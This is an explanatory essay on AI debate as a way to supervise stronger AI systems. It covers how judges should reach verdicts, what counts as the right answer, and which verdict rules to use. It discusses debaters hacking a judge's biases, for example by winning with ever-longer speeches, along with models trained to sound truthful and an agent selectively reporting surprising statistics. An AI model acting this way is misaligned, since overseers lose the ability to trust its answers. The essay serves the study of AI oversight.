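# How judges should determine what is true in AI debate

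## What a debate judge is asked to do

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more or can do more than the people responsible for them. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person, a panel or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that a judge who could not find the answer alone might still recognise it after two capable opponents had attacked each other's case.

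"Debate" also refers to methods in which several models discuss a problem and take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes these methods from debate before a judge. They are a different subject because no participant supervises another.

### Why use a weaker judge at all

Much of the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant relies on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that score well. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that once they can't, RLHF teaches a model to sound truthful, which is a different skill from being truthful.

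*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that does a quantitative social science project. The agent could compute hundreds of statistics for different subgroups, pick the most surprising one and write it up as though it had planned to study that subgroup from the start. No automatic test catches this reliably, and an expert who reads only the finished paper could easily miss it.

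Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much a human can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. There are others a person can't perform but can recognise when done well, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. In a third group, the flaw in a bad answer is too subtle for the person to spot. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be wrong and need criticising in turn, and continuing this process leads to debate.

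The board game Go shows why the judge can be much weaker than the players. An amateur has no way to assess a move recommended by AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human. But if a second copy of AlphaZero replies and the two copies play until the game is over, the amateur only has to count the score.

Developers may also use a weaker judge simply because they have no stronger one. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) consider it natural for the previous generation of model to judge the next one during training. Their experiment at Google DeepMind imitates this by having a small Gemini model judge a larger one on mathematics problems.

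### The game and its reward

In its simplest form a debate runs as follows.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner.
5. The winner's gain is the loser's loss, so each debater does best by maximising its own chance of winning.

The judge needs an instruction for the fourth step. Irving and colleagues ask the judge to decide which debater gave the "most true, useful information". Other researchers prefer different verdict rules, and the choice of rule matters more than it seems to.

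The verdict then becomes a reward in training. Kenton and colleagues have one debater, Alice, solve a problem and the other, Bob, criticise her solution. The judge model votes eight times independently, and each debater's reward is their share of the votes, so six votes for Alice give her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. One model plays both debaters, and the training algorithm adjusts it to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. When the judges are human and have little time, another model can learn to predict their verdicts and replace them in most debates.

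After training, a user can skip the debate and take the answer from step two. A judge's work during training is therefore closer to teaching than to settling a case. If she rewards a misleading style of argument, the next version of the model will use that style more.

Experimenters need a baseline to test whether having an opponent helps the judge. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for one answer. They assign that answer at random, so the expert defends the wrong one half the time. They describe this as a worst-case version of RLHF because it makes explicit the dishonesty that RLHF might produce unnoticed. Debate experiments usually assign sides as well. In the 2018 proposal, by contrast, debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so nobody has to lie.

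### How one argument can stand for all of them

Irving and colleagues illustrate the debate game with a traveller who asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. The traveller is the judge, and she can compare two destinations even though she couldn't survey every place on earth. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because her passport won't arrive in time. That puts Alaska ahead until Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no further argument that would change the traveller's mind, she resigns and Bob wins.

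It matters that the debate ends when a debater gives up rather than when the judge feels sure. After Bob's opening, the traveller might have felt sure of Bali because she had forgotten about her passport. One statement later, she might have felt just as sure of Alaska because she had never heard of the expedited service.

Most of what bears on the question never came up in the debate. *AI safety via debate* lists some of it, such as Bali's beaches and Alaska's mild summers. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) adds another way the argument could have gone, in which Alice objects that Bali is far too hot, Bob replies that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold, Alice says Alaska is pleasant in summer, and Bob points out that it's January. All such sequences form a tree, with a branch for every possible reply. The full reason Bali is the right answer is the whole tree, which is too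 big for anyone to read. Even five possible replies at each of six turns make 15,625 different debates.

The traveller reads only one of them. That is enough if Alice and Bob both want to win and are good enough at the game to foresee which arguments will fail. Alice would then choose the objection with the best prospects, which was the passport, and it failed. The traveller can infer, without checking, that the heat, the jet lag and the price of the flight would have failed too, because Alice would have used any objection that could win. The same reasoning covers the replies that Bob passed over.

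All of this depends on how well the debaters argue. If there is a decisive objection to Bali and Alice doesn't think of it, the traveller goes to the wrong place and has no way of knowing. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may get away with a false claim because he can't refute it. One proposal is therefore to have the same model play both sides, which at least keeps them evenly matched.

The reasoning also explains why a debater who changes her answer should lose. If Alice answers Bob's "Bali" with "Wait, no, Hawaii!", she should lose even if Hawaii is the best choice of all. A fully trained debater ought to have said Hawaii at the start, and rewarding the switch would remove the pressure to do so. This rule would be rude in ordinary conversation, where people are entitled to learn from each other as they talk.

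### The central claim

Everything so far depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They present it as a hypothesis that experiments must check in each setting. If it holds, they hope the game has an equilibrium in which both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can and neither would gain by changing strategy alone. Training might still not find that equilibrium or stay there. They describe a cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, until one of them starts lying again and wins.

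The intuition behind the claim is that a lie needs other lies to support it. In a game the same researchers built, two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. Alice says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to pretend the animal is a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that there should then be green above or below it, and Bob has to invent something else. This continues until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice can reveal.

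The honest side usually won in informal play, but this is weak evidence, as *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* concedes. A judge could expose a human liar with tactics that might not work on an AI, such as asking both players to name as many details as possible in fifteen seconds.

A refutation also has to persuade the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories in which one side, sometimes the true one and sometimes the false one, could use jargon, padding, fallacious reasoning or an early anchor for the judge's opinion. On average, these devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. The researchers had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one AI judge beforehand, so the same devices probably have a smaller effect in an ordinary debate.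 The result still shows that having an opponent doesn't cancel them out.

By contrast, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that human judges became more accurate after a debate but not after a consultancy, while results for AI judges were mixed. The claim may well be true for some judges and false for others. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests this could happen because debate amplifies a judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. If the judge's ability is above some threshold, honest debaters help her overcome her biases, but below it debaters learn to exploit them. The threshold is an intuition, and nobody has located it.

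### What a perfect judge could settle

Irving and colleagues also asked how hard a question debate could settle if the debaters argued perfectly. To get a mathematical answer, they replaced the human judge with a computer program that reads the debate and outputs yes or no. The program must run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists use polynomial time as a rough boundary between practical and impractical computations.

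PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes many problems for which every known method needs exponential time, such as working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go on an arbitrarily large board. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge that reaches the right answer when the debaters play optimally over a polynomial number of statements.

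In symbols, write *H* for the judge, *q* for the question and *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on for the statements. Alice can win if

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1,

which reads: there is an opening for Alice such that, whatever Bob replies, there is an answer for Alice, and so on, after which the judge says yes. With no statements at all, the judge can settle only what she can compute herself, the class P. With a single statement from one system she can settle problems whose solutions are easy to check, the class NP. Each further exchange extends her reach, and letting the number of exchanges grow with the question takes it to PSPACE.

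For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers below 100, when there are 25. Bob makes her give separate counts for the primes below 50 and those from 50 up. The true counts are 15 and 10, so if hers add up to 26, at least one is wrong. Bob picks a wrong count, she splits that range in the same way, and after at most seven splits she is making a false claim about a single number. The judge only has to check a few additions and whether that number is prime. For numbers up to a hundred digits long, the same procedure takes about 330 splits, though no computer could count those primes.

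*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how little a debate judge can need to read. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of a computation, and the other, Bob, points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads only Bob's pointer, the disputed step and its two inputs. For a computation of about a million elementary logical steps, this is 23 bits.

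These results assume a judge who applies her procedure without mistakes, always gives the same verdict on the same transcript, and is unaffected by eloquence. The theorem also lets the designer choose a judge to fit the problem, whereas in practice the designer has to work with the judges available. The debaters are assumed to have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) notes that the honest side may have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. Debaters with ordinary limits run into obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither the judge nor the opponent can locate. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies. Their value is in ruling out the objection that a weak judge could never, even in principle, supervise anything much stronger than herself.

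### Ways of being a weaker judge

A judge can be at a disadvantage because of an information gap, meaning the debaters have seen something she hasn't. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the debaters had read a science fiction story and the judge had not. They could show her short quotations that software verified as genuine, and one well-chosen sentence can close much of such a gap.

A skill gap is harder to close. For example, everyone may be looking at the same chess position, but only the debaters see a forced win eight moves deep. They have no missing text to quote to the judge, so they have to take her through the moves, and she has to follow them.

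People worry about the skill gap between very capable AI and its human judges, yet many experiments use an information gap as a stand-in. Irving and colleagues did so openly in 2018, when few systems outperformed humans at language tasks. They proposed using debaters who knew more than the judge in place of debaters who reasoned better, and tested the idea with debaters who saw a handwritten digit and a judge who saw only the few pixels they revealed. Success in such a test doesn't guarantee success when debaters have no extra information to reveal. Carro and colleagues therefore gave their debaters no privileged access to the answers and relied on a stronger model arguing before weaker models and laypeople. Even this setup mixes the two gaps, because a layperson judging a claim about supersonic airliners lacks facts as well as practice.

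Judges' mistakes also come in two kinds, which need different remedies. A tired judge who misreads a figure in a sum makes a random error. Asking her again the next day, or asking two colleagues, will probably produce a majority for the right answer. A judge who mistakes length for rigour makes a systematic error, and she will keep making it however many times she is asked. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says that repeating the same question enough times corrects for random errors, but that a protocol needs different questions where the judge is systematically wrong.

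Training makes a judge's systematic errors more dangerous than her random ones. Kenton and colleagues collected eight votes on each debate, which reduces random error but doesn't correct for the judge's consistent preferences. In their early runs, which had no word limit, the critic exploited the judge's preference for long speeches, making its own longer and longer until it won on almost every problem. They think debate training will probably produce this kind of exploitation, called judge hacking, unless designers restrict the players.

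### What the designer has to decide

Anyone who sets up a debate has to make several choices before it starts. In the holiday example, they must decide whether the right destination is the one the traveller would choose today or the one she would choose if she knew everything about both places. They must tell her whether to reward the likelier answer or the more informative debater. They must also decide what she may take on trust. For example, she might be able to look up how long an expedited passport takes, or she might have to rely on Bob's claim.

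The debaters also need rules on how much they may say and whether Alice may switch to Hawaii. The traveller may be a poor judge of travel arguments, in which case the designer could train her, replace her or add other judges. Even a good panel will get some verdicts wrong, so the designer must decide how many errors the procedure should be able to tolerate, and on which questions.

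## Settling what counts as the right answer

A judge can be wrong only relative to some standard. Suppose the traveller in the holiday debate picks Alaska and has a miserable week there. She may have judged badly, or judged well and had bad luck with the weather. To tell which, we have to know what her verdict was supposed to match. It could be the place she wanted when she asked, the place experienced travel agents would have recommended, or the place she would have picked if she had known everything about both.

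Judges need a standard so that they know what to look for, and experimenters need one to measure how often judges succeed. The same standard may not work for both. For example, a judge can try to find the truth about a question nobody has answered, but experimenters can't check whether her verdict is correct.

### Three candidates

The easiest standard to use is what researchers call ground truth, a fact that somebody has established without the debate, such as whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. But ground truth exists mainly for questions that don't need a debate. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell point out that if developers had a source of truth for the hard questions, they would train models on it directly. Experiments therefore test judges on substitute questions, and designers have to hope that the judges' performance carries over to the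 hard ones.

Another option is to treat what experts agree on as the right answer. Irving and Askell call this approximate truth and consider it good enough for experiments. In one informal debate at OpenAI, the question was how fast a quantum computer could solve Boolean satisfiability, which means deciding whether any combination of inputs makes a logical circuit output "true". Nobody has proved the answer. Both debaters believed that the time needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but one had to argue that it grows only as the square of that number. Every judge picked the sincere debater. If somebody later finds a fast quantum algorithm, the judges will have picked the wrong answer even though they correctly identified who was sincere.

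The third candidate is meant for questions that have a right answer but that people can't answer reliably, because they are biased, lack specialist knowledge, or run out of time or mental capacity. Irving and Askell take the right answer to be the one a person would give if she had all the knowledge in the world, could think for as long as she liked, and had been shown her biases in a way that helped her avoid them. They call this reflective equilibrium, a term that in moral philosophy usually has the narrower meaning of adjusting one's principles and one's judgements about particular cases until they fit together.

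This standard is attractive because it applies to questions about what someone should do as well as to questions of fact. It also explains how debate might help, since each exchange can supply missing knowledge or expose a bias. But nobody can consult the idealised judge to check the real judge's answers.

### Sugden's objection

The idealised judge may also have no definite opinion to consult. The economist Robert Sugden raised this problem about his own field. People's choices often depend on circumstances that shouldn't matter under standard rational choice theory. Many economists treat such choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have preferred if she had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteaux and Sugden, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach assumes a rational agent inside each person, trapped in an outer psychological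 shell. Sugden (2015), in *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, adds that this inner agent's hidden preferences explain nothing about how people choose.

Collins, in *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*, asks which context is right if even the hidden preferences depend on context. Suppose the traveller prefers Bali when the debate opens with beaches and Alaska when it opens with glaciers. She learns the same facts either way and makes no logical error. More knowledge and time won't obviously show which order was correct. If neither was, there is no single fact about what she would choose on reflection, so neither verdict can be a mistake by that standard.

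*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a way to keep corrected preferences without the inner agent. It separates procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural view, a corrected preference is one that would make her attitudes coherent, and no hidden part of her has to hold it already. This deals with the complaint about psychology but doesn't guarantee a unique answer, because Bali and Alaska might each fit with everything else she wants.

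Irving and Askell quote Sugden and concede much to him. They don't expect people to have philosophically consistent values, and they warn that reflective equilibrium may break down when applied to real human judgement. But they argue that debate can work without reflective equilibrium. Two sides can try to convince a judge who relies on heuristics, intuition and emotion, and researchers can test whether the results are good. If they aren't, an AI system can admit uncertainty or do nothing.

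That defends debate better than it defends the standard, because anyone running an experiment with real, inconsistent judges still has to decide which verdicts count as correct. The objection is strongest for questions about what somebody wants. It is weaker for a question like how far away the Moon is, because the judge's psychology affects whether she finds the answer but not what the answer is.

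### Whether winning makes an answer right

If nobody can say what the fully informed traveller would want, a designer might abandon independent standards and define the right answer as whatever wins a properly run debate. Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999) describes three ways a procedure can relate to its result, which help show what this definition would involve.

In perfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard for the right outcome and a procedure guaranteed to meet it. If several people want equal shares of a cake, one of them cuts it and takes the last piece. He cuts equally because otherwise he will end up with the smallest slice. A criminal trial is imperfect procedural justice. The court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, but no set of rules always achieves this, so properly conducted trials sometimes convict innocent people. In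 pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard. After a series of fair bets, whatever money each gambler holds is fair simply because the bets produced it.

The PSPACE theorem makes debate look like Rawls's example of dividing a cake, because a right answer exists beforehand and perfect debaters lead a flawless judge to it. Rawls has to assume that the man cutting the cake can cut accurately and wants a large piece. Similarly, the theorem has to assume that debaters want to win and never miss an argument. Debates with real participants are more like trials, where a verdict is evidence about something that was already true or false.

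Morss disagrees with Rawls even about trials and suggests that pure procedural justice best represents what people want from criminal courts. Courts have reasons to treat a properly reached verdict as settling the matter, such as letting an acquitted person get on with her life. Those reasons don't apply to an AI system's claim that a bridge will hold a forty-tonne lorry.

The gambling model also fits badly with how developers intend to use debate. Rawls stresses that a fair procedure makes its outcome fair only if people actually carry it out, so a distribution of money isn't fair just because fair bets could have produced it. Developers hope to train a model through debates and then let users take its answers without a debate. If winning a debate were what made an answer right, those undebated answers wouldn't count as right. They are worth having only if debate tends to find answers that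 are right whether or not anyone debates them.

### Truth as the aim

The philosopher Alvin Goldman defended a general version of this view. In *Social Epistemology* (1999), he evaluates social practices by how much they help people reach the truth, and he treats truth as independent of what anyone believes. He rejects agreement as the goal because a consensus that the earth is flat would not be an intellectual achievement. In *Foundations of social epistemics*, he also rejects expert opinion as the basic standard. On his view, the quantum debaters' shared belief is evidence about how fast quantum computers can be, but the answer depends on which algorithms exist.

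Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar, who studied a laboratory's daily work, held that a scientific fact comes into being when scientists stop contesting a statement. Goldman replies that discussion may explain why the scientists came to agree, but that this doesn't rule out facts that make the statement true or false. A debate judge can make a similar mistake by treating a claim as true because it went unchallenged, when the opponent may have missed it.

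Goldman measures possession of truth by degrees of belief. If someone's credence in a claim rises from 0.40 to 0.80, that is a gain if the claim is true and a loss if it is false. He and Moshe Shaked proved that a person who updates by Bayes' rule will gain on average, as long as she correctly estimates how likely the evidence is if the claim is true and if it is false. The proof excludes people who are already certain, and evidence that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false.

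For example, suppose a judge starts with a credence of 0.4 that Alice's answer is right, and that answers like it are right four times in ten. She watches for whether Alice makes a point that Bob can't rebut. She believes this happens 60% of the time when Alice is right and 20% of the time when Alice is wrong. If it happens, her credence becomes

(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 0.67,

and if it doesn't, her credence falls to 0.25. When her estimates are accurate, her average credence in Alice's answer after the debate is 0.5 if the answer is right and 0.33 if it is wrong, so she has moved in the correct direction either way.

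Now suppose training has taught Alice to make points Bob can't rebut 60% of the time, whether or not she is right. A judge who keeps using the old estimates will finish with an average credence of 0.5 in both cases. Her average credence in the right answer rises by 0.1 in the four debates out of ten where Alice is right and falls by 0.1 in the other six, so listening to the debate leaves her worse informed on average. A judge who aims at truth in Goldman's sense therefore has to know how often a sign of honesty accompanies honesty, and this can change as the debaters improve.

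The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1878), in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, instead defined truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". He gives the example of the speed of light, which different people could work out from transits of Venus, eclipses of Jupiter's moons or laboratory measurements. Their results may differ at first but converge as each method improves.

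Peirce denies that people could make a falsehood true by agreeing on it, because truth doesn't depend on what any finite number of people think. Humanity could hold a false belief until it died out, and the truth would still be whatever later investigators, perhaps of another species, would reach if they kept going. Some facts seem lost forever, such as the contents of vanished ancient books. Peirce replies that, for any meaningful question, we can't rule out that enough investigation would settle it, and he notes that a few years earlier nobody would have expected to learn what stars are made of. This is more a hope than an argument, since a burned book may leave no trace. Goldman's account avoids this difficulty, because on it a forgotten fact can be true even if nobody could ever recover it.

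Peirce's account gives a judge a practical test, which is whether the leading answer would survive further investigation. An answer that is ahead only because time ran out may not. Peirce also complained about medieval professors who each occupied a vacant philosophical position and defended it like a fortress. AI debaters do much the same because they are rewarded for winning. The judge has no position to defend, so she can ask where the inquiry would end up if both debaters continued.

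Neither account explains how to treat verdicts when everyone knows some will be wrong. Democracies have this problem with votes. *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund 2009) starts from an ideal discussion and looks for ways to counteract the damage when real discussions depart from it. Estlund's view, which he calls epistemic proceduralism, is roughly that a mistaken law can still be legitimate if it came from a fair procedure that tends to find right answers more often than chance and more often than the alternatives that could be justified to everybody. The justification must be one to which no reasonable citizen could object. Someone who loses the vote can still believe the law is wrong while accepting that it is the law.

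A developer can likewise use debate verdicts as training rewards without believing every one of them, provided that debate is more accurate than the other methods available to her. Fairness alone wouldn't be enough, because tossing a coin between the two answers would also be fair. Even if debate has a good record, that doesn't justify treating a particular answer as certain.

Fabienne Peter criticises Estlund for putting so much weight on correctness. In *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, she argues that his view can't properly explain why having people who think differently is productive. Her criticism is relevant when two careful judges keep reaching opposite verdicts. A designer who assumes that one of them has made a mistake may not notice that they have understood the question differently, or that it has no single answer.

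### A question about values

A debate about whether a city should close its centre to cars will largely concern facts, such as the effect on air pollution and on shops' takings, and a judge can be right or wrong about those. But two residents who accept the same facts may still disagree because one cares more about clean air and the other about being able to drive her father to the doctor. Irving and Askell expect some disagreements of this kind to survive any amount of reflection. If they do, the question may have a right answer for each resident but no single right answer for the city.

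The designer can sometimes solve this by specifying whose values count. The question "Would most residents support the closure if they knew its effects?" has a true answer, even if it is hard to find. Goldman similarly argues that although people invented the category of manslaughter, once they have defined it, whether a particular act falls under it is a matter of fact.

The question needs careful wording. Irving and Askell mention the trust game, an experiment in which one player gives money to another and hopes to get some of it back. In a given community, the right thing may be to return at least half. An experimenter could discover this by asking earlier players how much the second player should return, but not by asking how much most players do return.

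Experimenters may also be able to catch a judge's mistakes without knowing the whole answer. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers about 5,000 résumés under white-sounding or African American-sounding names, and the name affected the chance of a reply. As Irving and Askell note, we don't know which candidates the employers should have called, but most people would agree that the name shouldn't matter. An experimenter could therefore hold two debates about the same résumé under different names. If the judge consistently gave different verdicts, the experimenter would know the judge was making mistakes without knowing which verdicts were right.

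When people still disagree, the most accurate answer may be to say so and explain why. Irving and Askell suggest that an AI system could then choose an action that is reasonable on either view, or wait for people to deliberate further. They admit that waiting isn't always possible, such as when a car's brakes have failed and the driver has to swerve left or right.

### Two wrong answers

Suppose Alice says there are 26 prime numbers below 100 and Bob says there are 60. The correct number is 25. The judge can't succeed if her task is to pick the true answer, but if it is to pick the better one, she should choose Alice's.

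Comparisons like this are still useful in training. Rewarding 26 over 60 moves the model closer to the right answer, and a later debater who says 25 can beat both. But someone may read the verdict and wrongly conclude that there are 26 primes.

The judge can avoid giving that impression by assigning each answer its own probability. If she gives Alice's answer probability *p*₁ and Bob's *p*₂, the designer can give Alice a reward of *p*₁ − *p*₂ and Bob a reward of *p*₂ − *p*₁. The two probabilities don't have to add up to one. Both debaters get zero if their answers are both bad, at 0.05 each, or equivalent and good, at 0.95 each, but the designer can tell the two cases apart from the probabilities.

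### A true answer that misleads

An AI agent that computes hundreds of statistics and reports the most surprising one may not say anything false. Suppose it studies a job training scheme that has no effect on anybody's earnings, and tests 200 subgroups. At the usual 5% threshold, about ten subgroups will show a statistically significant difference by chance. The agent reports that left-handed men over fifty earned significantly more if they had taken part. This is true of the data, but a reader will wrongly conclude that the scheme works for such men.

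A judge who checks only the sentence will approve it. She gets a better result if she applies Goldman's measure to what the reader comes to believe, because the answer has made the reader more confident in a false claim. She should therefore ask what a sensible person would infer from the answer and whether that inference is true.

Irving and colleagues' instruction to reward "true, useful information" partly settles what counts as the right answer. If judges rewarded truth alone, they would favour answers too vague to be wrong, such as "somewhere warm" over "Bali". Rewarding usefulness discourages such answers, but usefulness can conflict with truth. For example, telling a traveller that her flight leaves an hour earlier than it does makes her more likely to catch it.

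A judge who trades truth off against usefulness will sometimes reward a helpful falsehood. Goldman accepts that other values can outweigh truth in some contexts, but people turn to a debate to find out what is true, and they can't weigh the truth against anything else if the judge has already sacrificed it. It seems better for the judge to require truth first and compare usefulness only among the answers that pass. This is harder than it sounds because useful answers often simplify, as "Bali is warm in January" does by leaving out the rain.

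### How to put the question

Some of these difficulties depend on the form of the question. In the 2018 proposal, debaters can give any answer. This lets them point out that a question rests on a false assumption, but it can also give the judge a clue unrelated to the arguments. If Alice answers first and knows the truth, she will say it, and Bob can only agree or defend a worse answer. A judge who realises this will favour Alice before reading the arguments, which gives Alice less reason to argue well.

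The debaters could answer simultaneously instead. But if one model plays both sides, the two answers will often be the same, leaving the judge nothing to decide. Researchers who discussed the problem in 2020 suggested sampling again until the answers differ, or rewarding variety early in training and then phasing out the reward. One worry was that training might eliminate the variety before the model had learned to defend good answers.

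The designer could also keep the order in which the debaters answer and hide it from the judge, but the debaters may reveal it. Alice could argue that Bob's answer is just what someone would pick after seeing hers, and she might be able to prove it if the debaters can inspect each other's internal workings.

When debaters are randomly assigned sides of a yes-or-no question, the judge has no reason to favour either one in advance. But one debater then always has to defend a falsehood, so the designer can no longer hope that both will tell the truth, only that the false side will lose if the debate is long enough. Also, the best answer to many yes-or-no questions is "it depends", and debates about them can turn into arguments over what the question means.

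Even when a question is precise, a judge who misreads it can reach the wrong answer. Irving and Askell describe a debate about whether P and BPP, two classes of computational problem, are probably equal. The layperson who sat with the debaters misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the layperson was thinking, so never corrected the misunderstanding. In a later debate about quantum computers, the judge could ask questions throughout.

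Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed that the debaters shouldn't share a question, because it can be very hard to tell whether two answers conflict. If both were asked how to irrigate a region, one might discuss fluid mechanics and the other how to share the benefits of public works.

In his version, the designer draws two claims that may be unrelated. Alice defends one and attacks the other, Bob does the reverse, and the judge decides who did better overall. Because the model learns only to defend and criticise claims, a user can't ask it a question directly after training. Instead, she would have it defend a claim such as "I will convince you that the best answer to 'What will the weather be like tomorrow?' is the first one I mention", and then take the first answer it gave.

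This solves the problem of identical answers, but critics thought that simpler training techniques could solve it too. They also argued that a shared question makes answers easier, though not easy, to compare. A judge who has to compare a defence of a weather forecast with one of a rocket design may reward whichever debater happened to get the easier claim.

The proposal also doesn't stop the judge from becoming complacent. Once the model is usually right, she may get used to giving high marks and stop examining the arguments. This is harder to do in a yes-or-no debate with assigned sides, because she knows one debater is defending a false answer but doesn't know which.

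## Choosing the rule for the verdict

Once the designer has settled the question, the judge needs a verdict rule, an instruction for choosing the winner based on the transcript. Her verdicts also train the debaters, who may learn very little if she simply votes for the answer she thinks is right.

In 2020 Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, set out three requirements for a verdict rule. It must make honesty the best strategy for fully trained debaters. It must also give useful feedback earlier in training, because otherwise the debaters may never reach that point. And a human must be able to follow it, whether the debaters argue badly or well. Demski tried several rules on a toy problem about adding up a list of numbers and found a flaw in each.

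### Eight numbers

Suppose the judge can add two numbers but can't keep track of a longer list, and the question is what 12, 7, 5, 9, 14, 3, 8 and 6 add up to. Alice says 64, which is right. Bob says 66.

Alice asks Bob for the sum of each half of the list. His two answers have to add up to 66, or the judge will notice, so at least one must be wrong. He says 33 and 33. Alice points to the second half, and Bob has to give sums for its two pairs that add up to 33. He says 17 and 16. Alice points to the 16, and the judge adds 8 and 6 herself and gets 14.

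| Part of the list | True sum | Bob's claim |
|---|---|---|
| All eight numbers | 64 | 66 |
| 12, 7, 5, 9 | 33 | 33 |
| 14, 3, 8, 6 | 31 | 33 |
| 14, 3 | 17 | 17 |
| 8, 6 | 14 | 16 |

Bob could have put the extra 2 somewhere else. If he had claimed 34 and 32, both halves would have been wrong and Alice could have challenged either. As in the prime-counting example, repeated splitting isolates the error wherever he puts it. The judge does three additions in all. For a list of 1,024 numbers she would do ten, while adding up the whole list would take 1,023.

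Now suppose Bob questions Alice. She says the two halves of the list sum to 33 and 31, and he picks the first half. She says the halves of that sum to 19 and 14, and he picks the 14. The judge adds 5 and 9 and finds that Alice is right about the 14. But the judge has checked only two of the eight numbers and is relying on Alice's word for the other six. The judge can conclude that the total is 64 only if Bob would have attacked a wrong sum had there been one. Much of the disagreement about verdict rules is about when the judge may draw that conclusion.

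### Voting for what the judge believes

Demski first considered the honest vote. Early in training, both debaters make a lot of mistakes. If Alice happens to split her total into halves, the judge has no reason to believe the half-sums. Bob's failure to object doesn't help, because he is bad at finding errors. The split doesn't change the judge's opinion, so Alice has no incentive to do it again. Demski compared this to school debating, where the issues are familiar and speakers can rarely say anything new about them. Judges who voted for the side they agreed with would seldom reward a good argument.

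Exposing an opponent's error can also do little to show that a debater is right. Suppose the judge thinks each debater has a 10% chance of being right, with an 80% chance that both are wrong. If Alice proves that Bob's total is false, the judge's credence in Alice's total rises from 10% to 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. Alice would win if the judge had to choose between the two, even though the judge has learned almost nothing about whether she is right.

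An exposed error often doesn't show that the total is false. For example, Bob might correctly say the total is 64 but get both halves wrong by splitting it into 34 and 30. A judge who votes for what she believes may still reasonably vote for him.

Late in training, the problem is that the judge trusts whoever answers first. If that is Alice, the judge will accept 64 without any splitting. The judge will also assume that Bob's objections are lies, so she won't much care whether Alice answers them. A suspicious judge won't accept the total, because one checked pair and a collection of unsupported sums aren't enough to establish it. Demski acknowledged that a moderately trusting judge might avoid both problems, but wanted to see an argument for it.

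Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, defended the honest vote. To make up for the poor early feedback, Kosoy suggested first training the system on human debates, or having it learn to predict human behaviour in general, including a judge's verdict. Kosoy also assumed that the designer would assign each debater a side of a yes-or-no question, and Demski agreed that this greatly reduces his objection.

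### Letting unrefuted claims stand

Judges of competitive school debates can follow a different convention. They treat a claim as true if nobody answers it and as false if somebody refutes it, unless somebody then refutes the refutation. This teaches debaters from the start to respond to each other. It also means the judge doesn't have to decide how much to trust them.

Demski thought the rule too bad to examine in detail, because it rewards whoever has the last word. Suppose Bob speaks last and says that 14, 3, 8 and 6 add up to 33. Alice can't reply, so the claim stands and 66 wins. The judge could reject statements she can see are false, but Bob will then finish with a claim about four numbers, which she can't check. If he knows how long the debate will last, he can plan for this from the beginning.

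As one remedy, Demski suggested ending the debate at random, with the same chance of stopping after every turn. If that chance is 10%, the opponent gets to reply to a false claim 90% of the time. This discourages most late lies, but a debater who is already losing may as well try one.

The last word does no harm when the judge can check it, as with the sum of a pair. So a better rule might accept a claim only to the extent that an opponent would have had time left to expose it if it were false.

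### Punishing the first falsehood

Demski also considered a stricter rule, prompted by the instruction that a debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii should lose. Under this rule, the first debater to say something the judge recognises as false loses. The opponent may help the judge recognise it, but only with arguments she can verify. If she recognises no false statement from either debater, she votes for what she believes.

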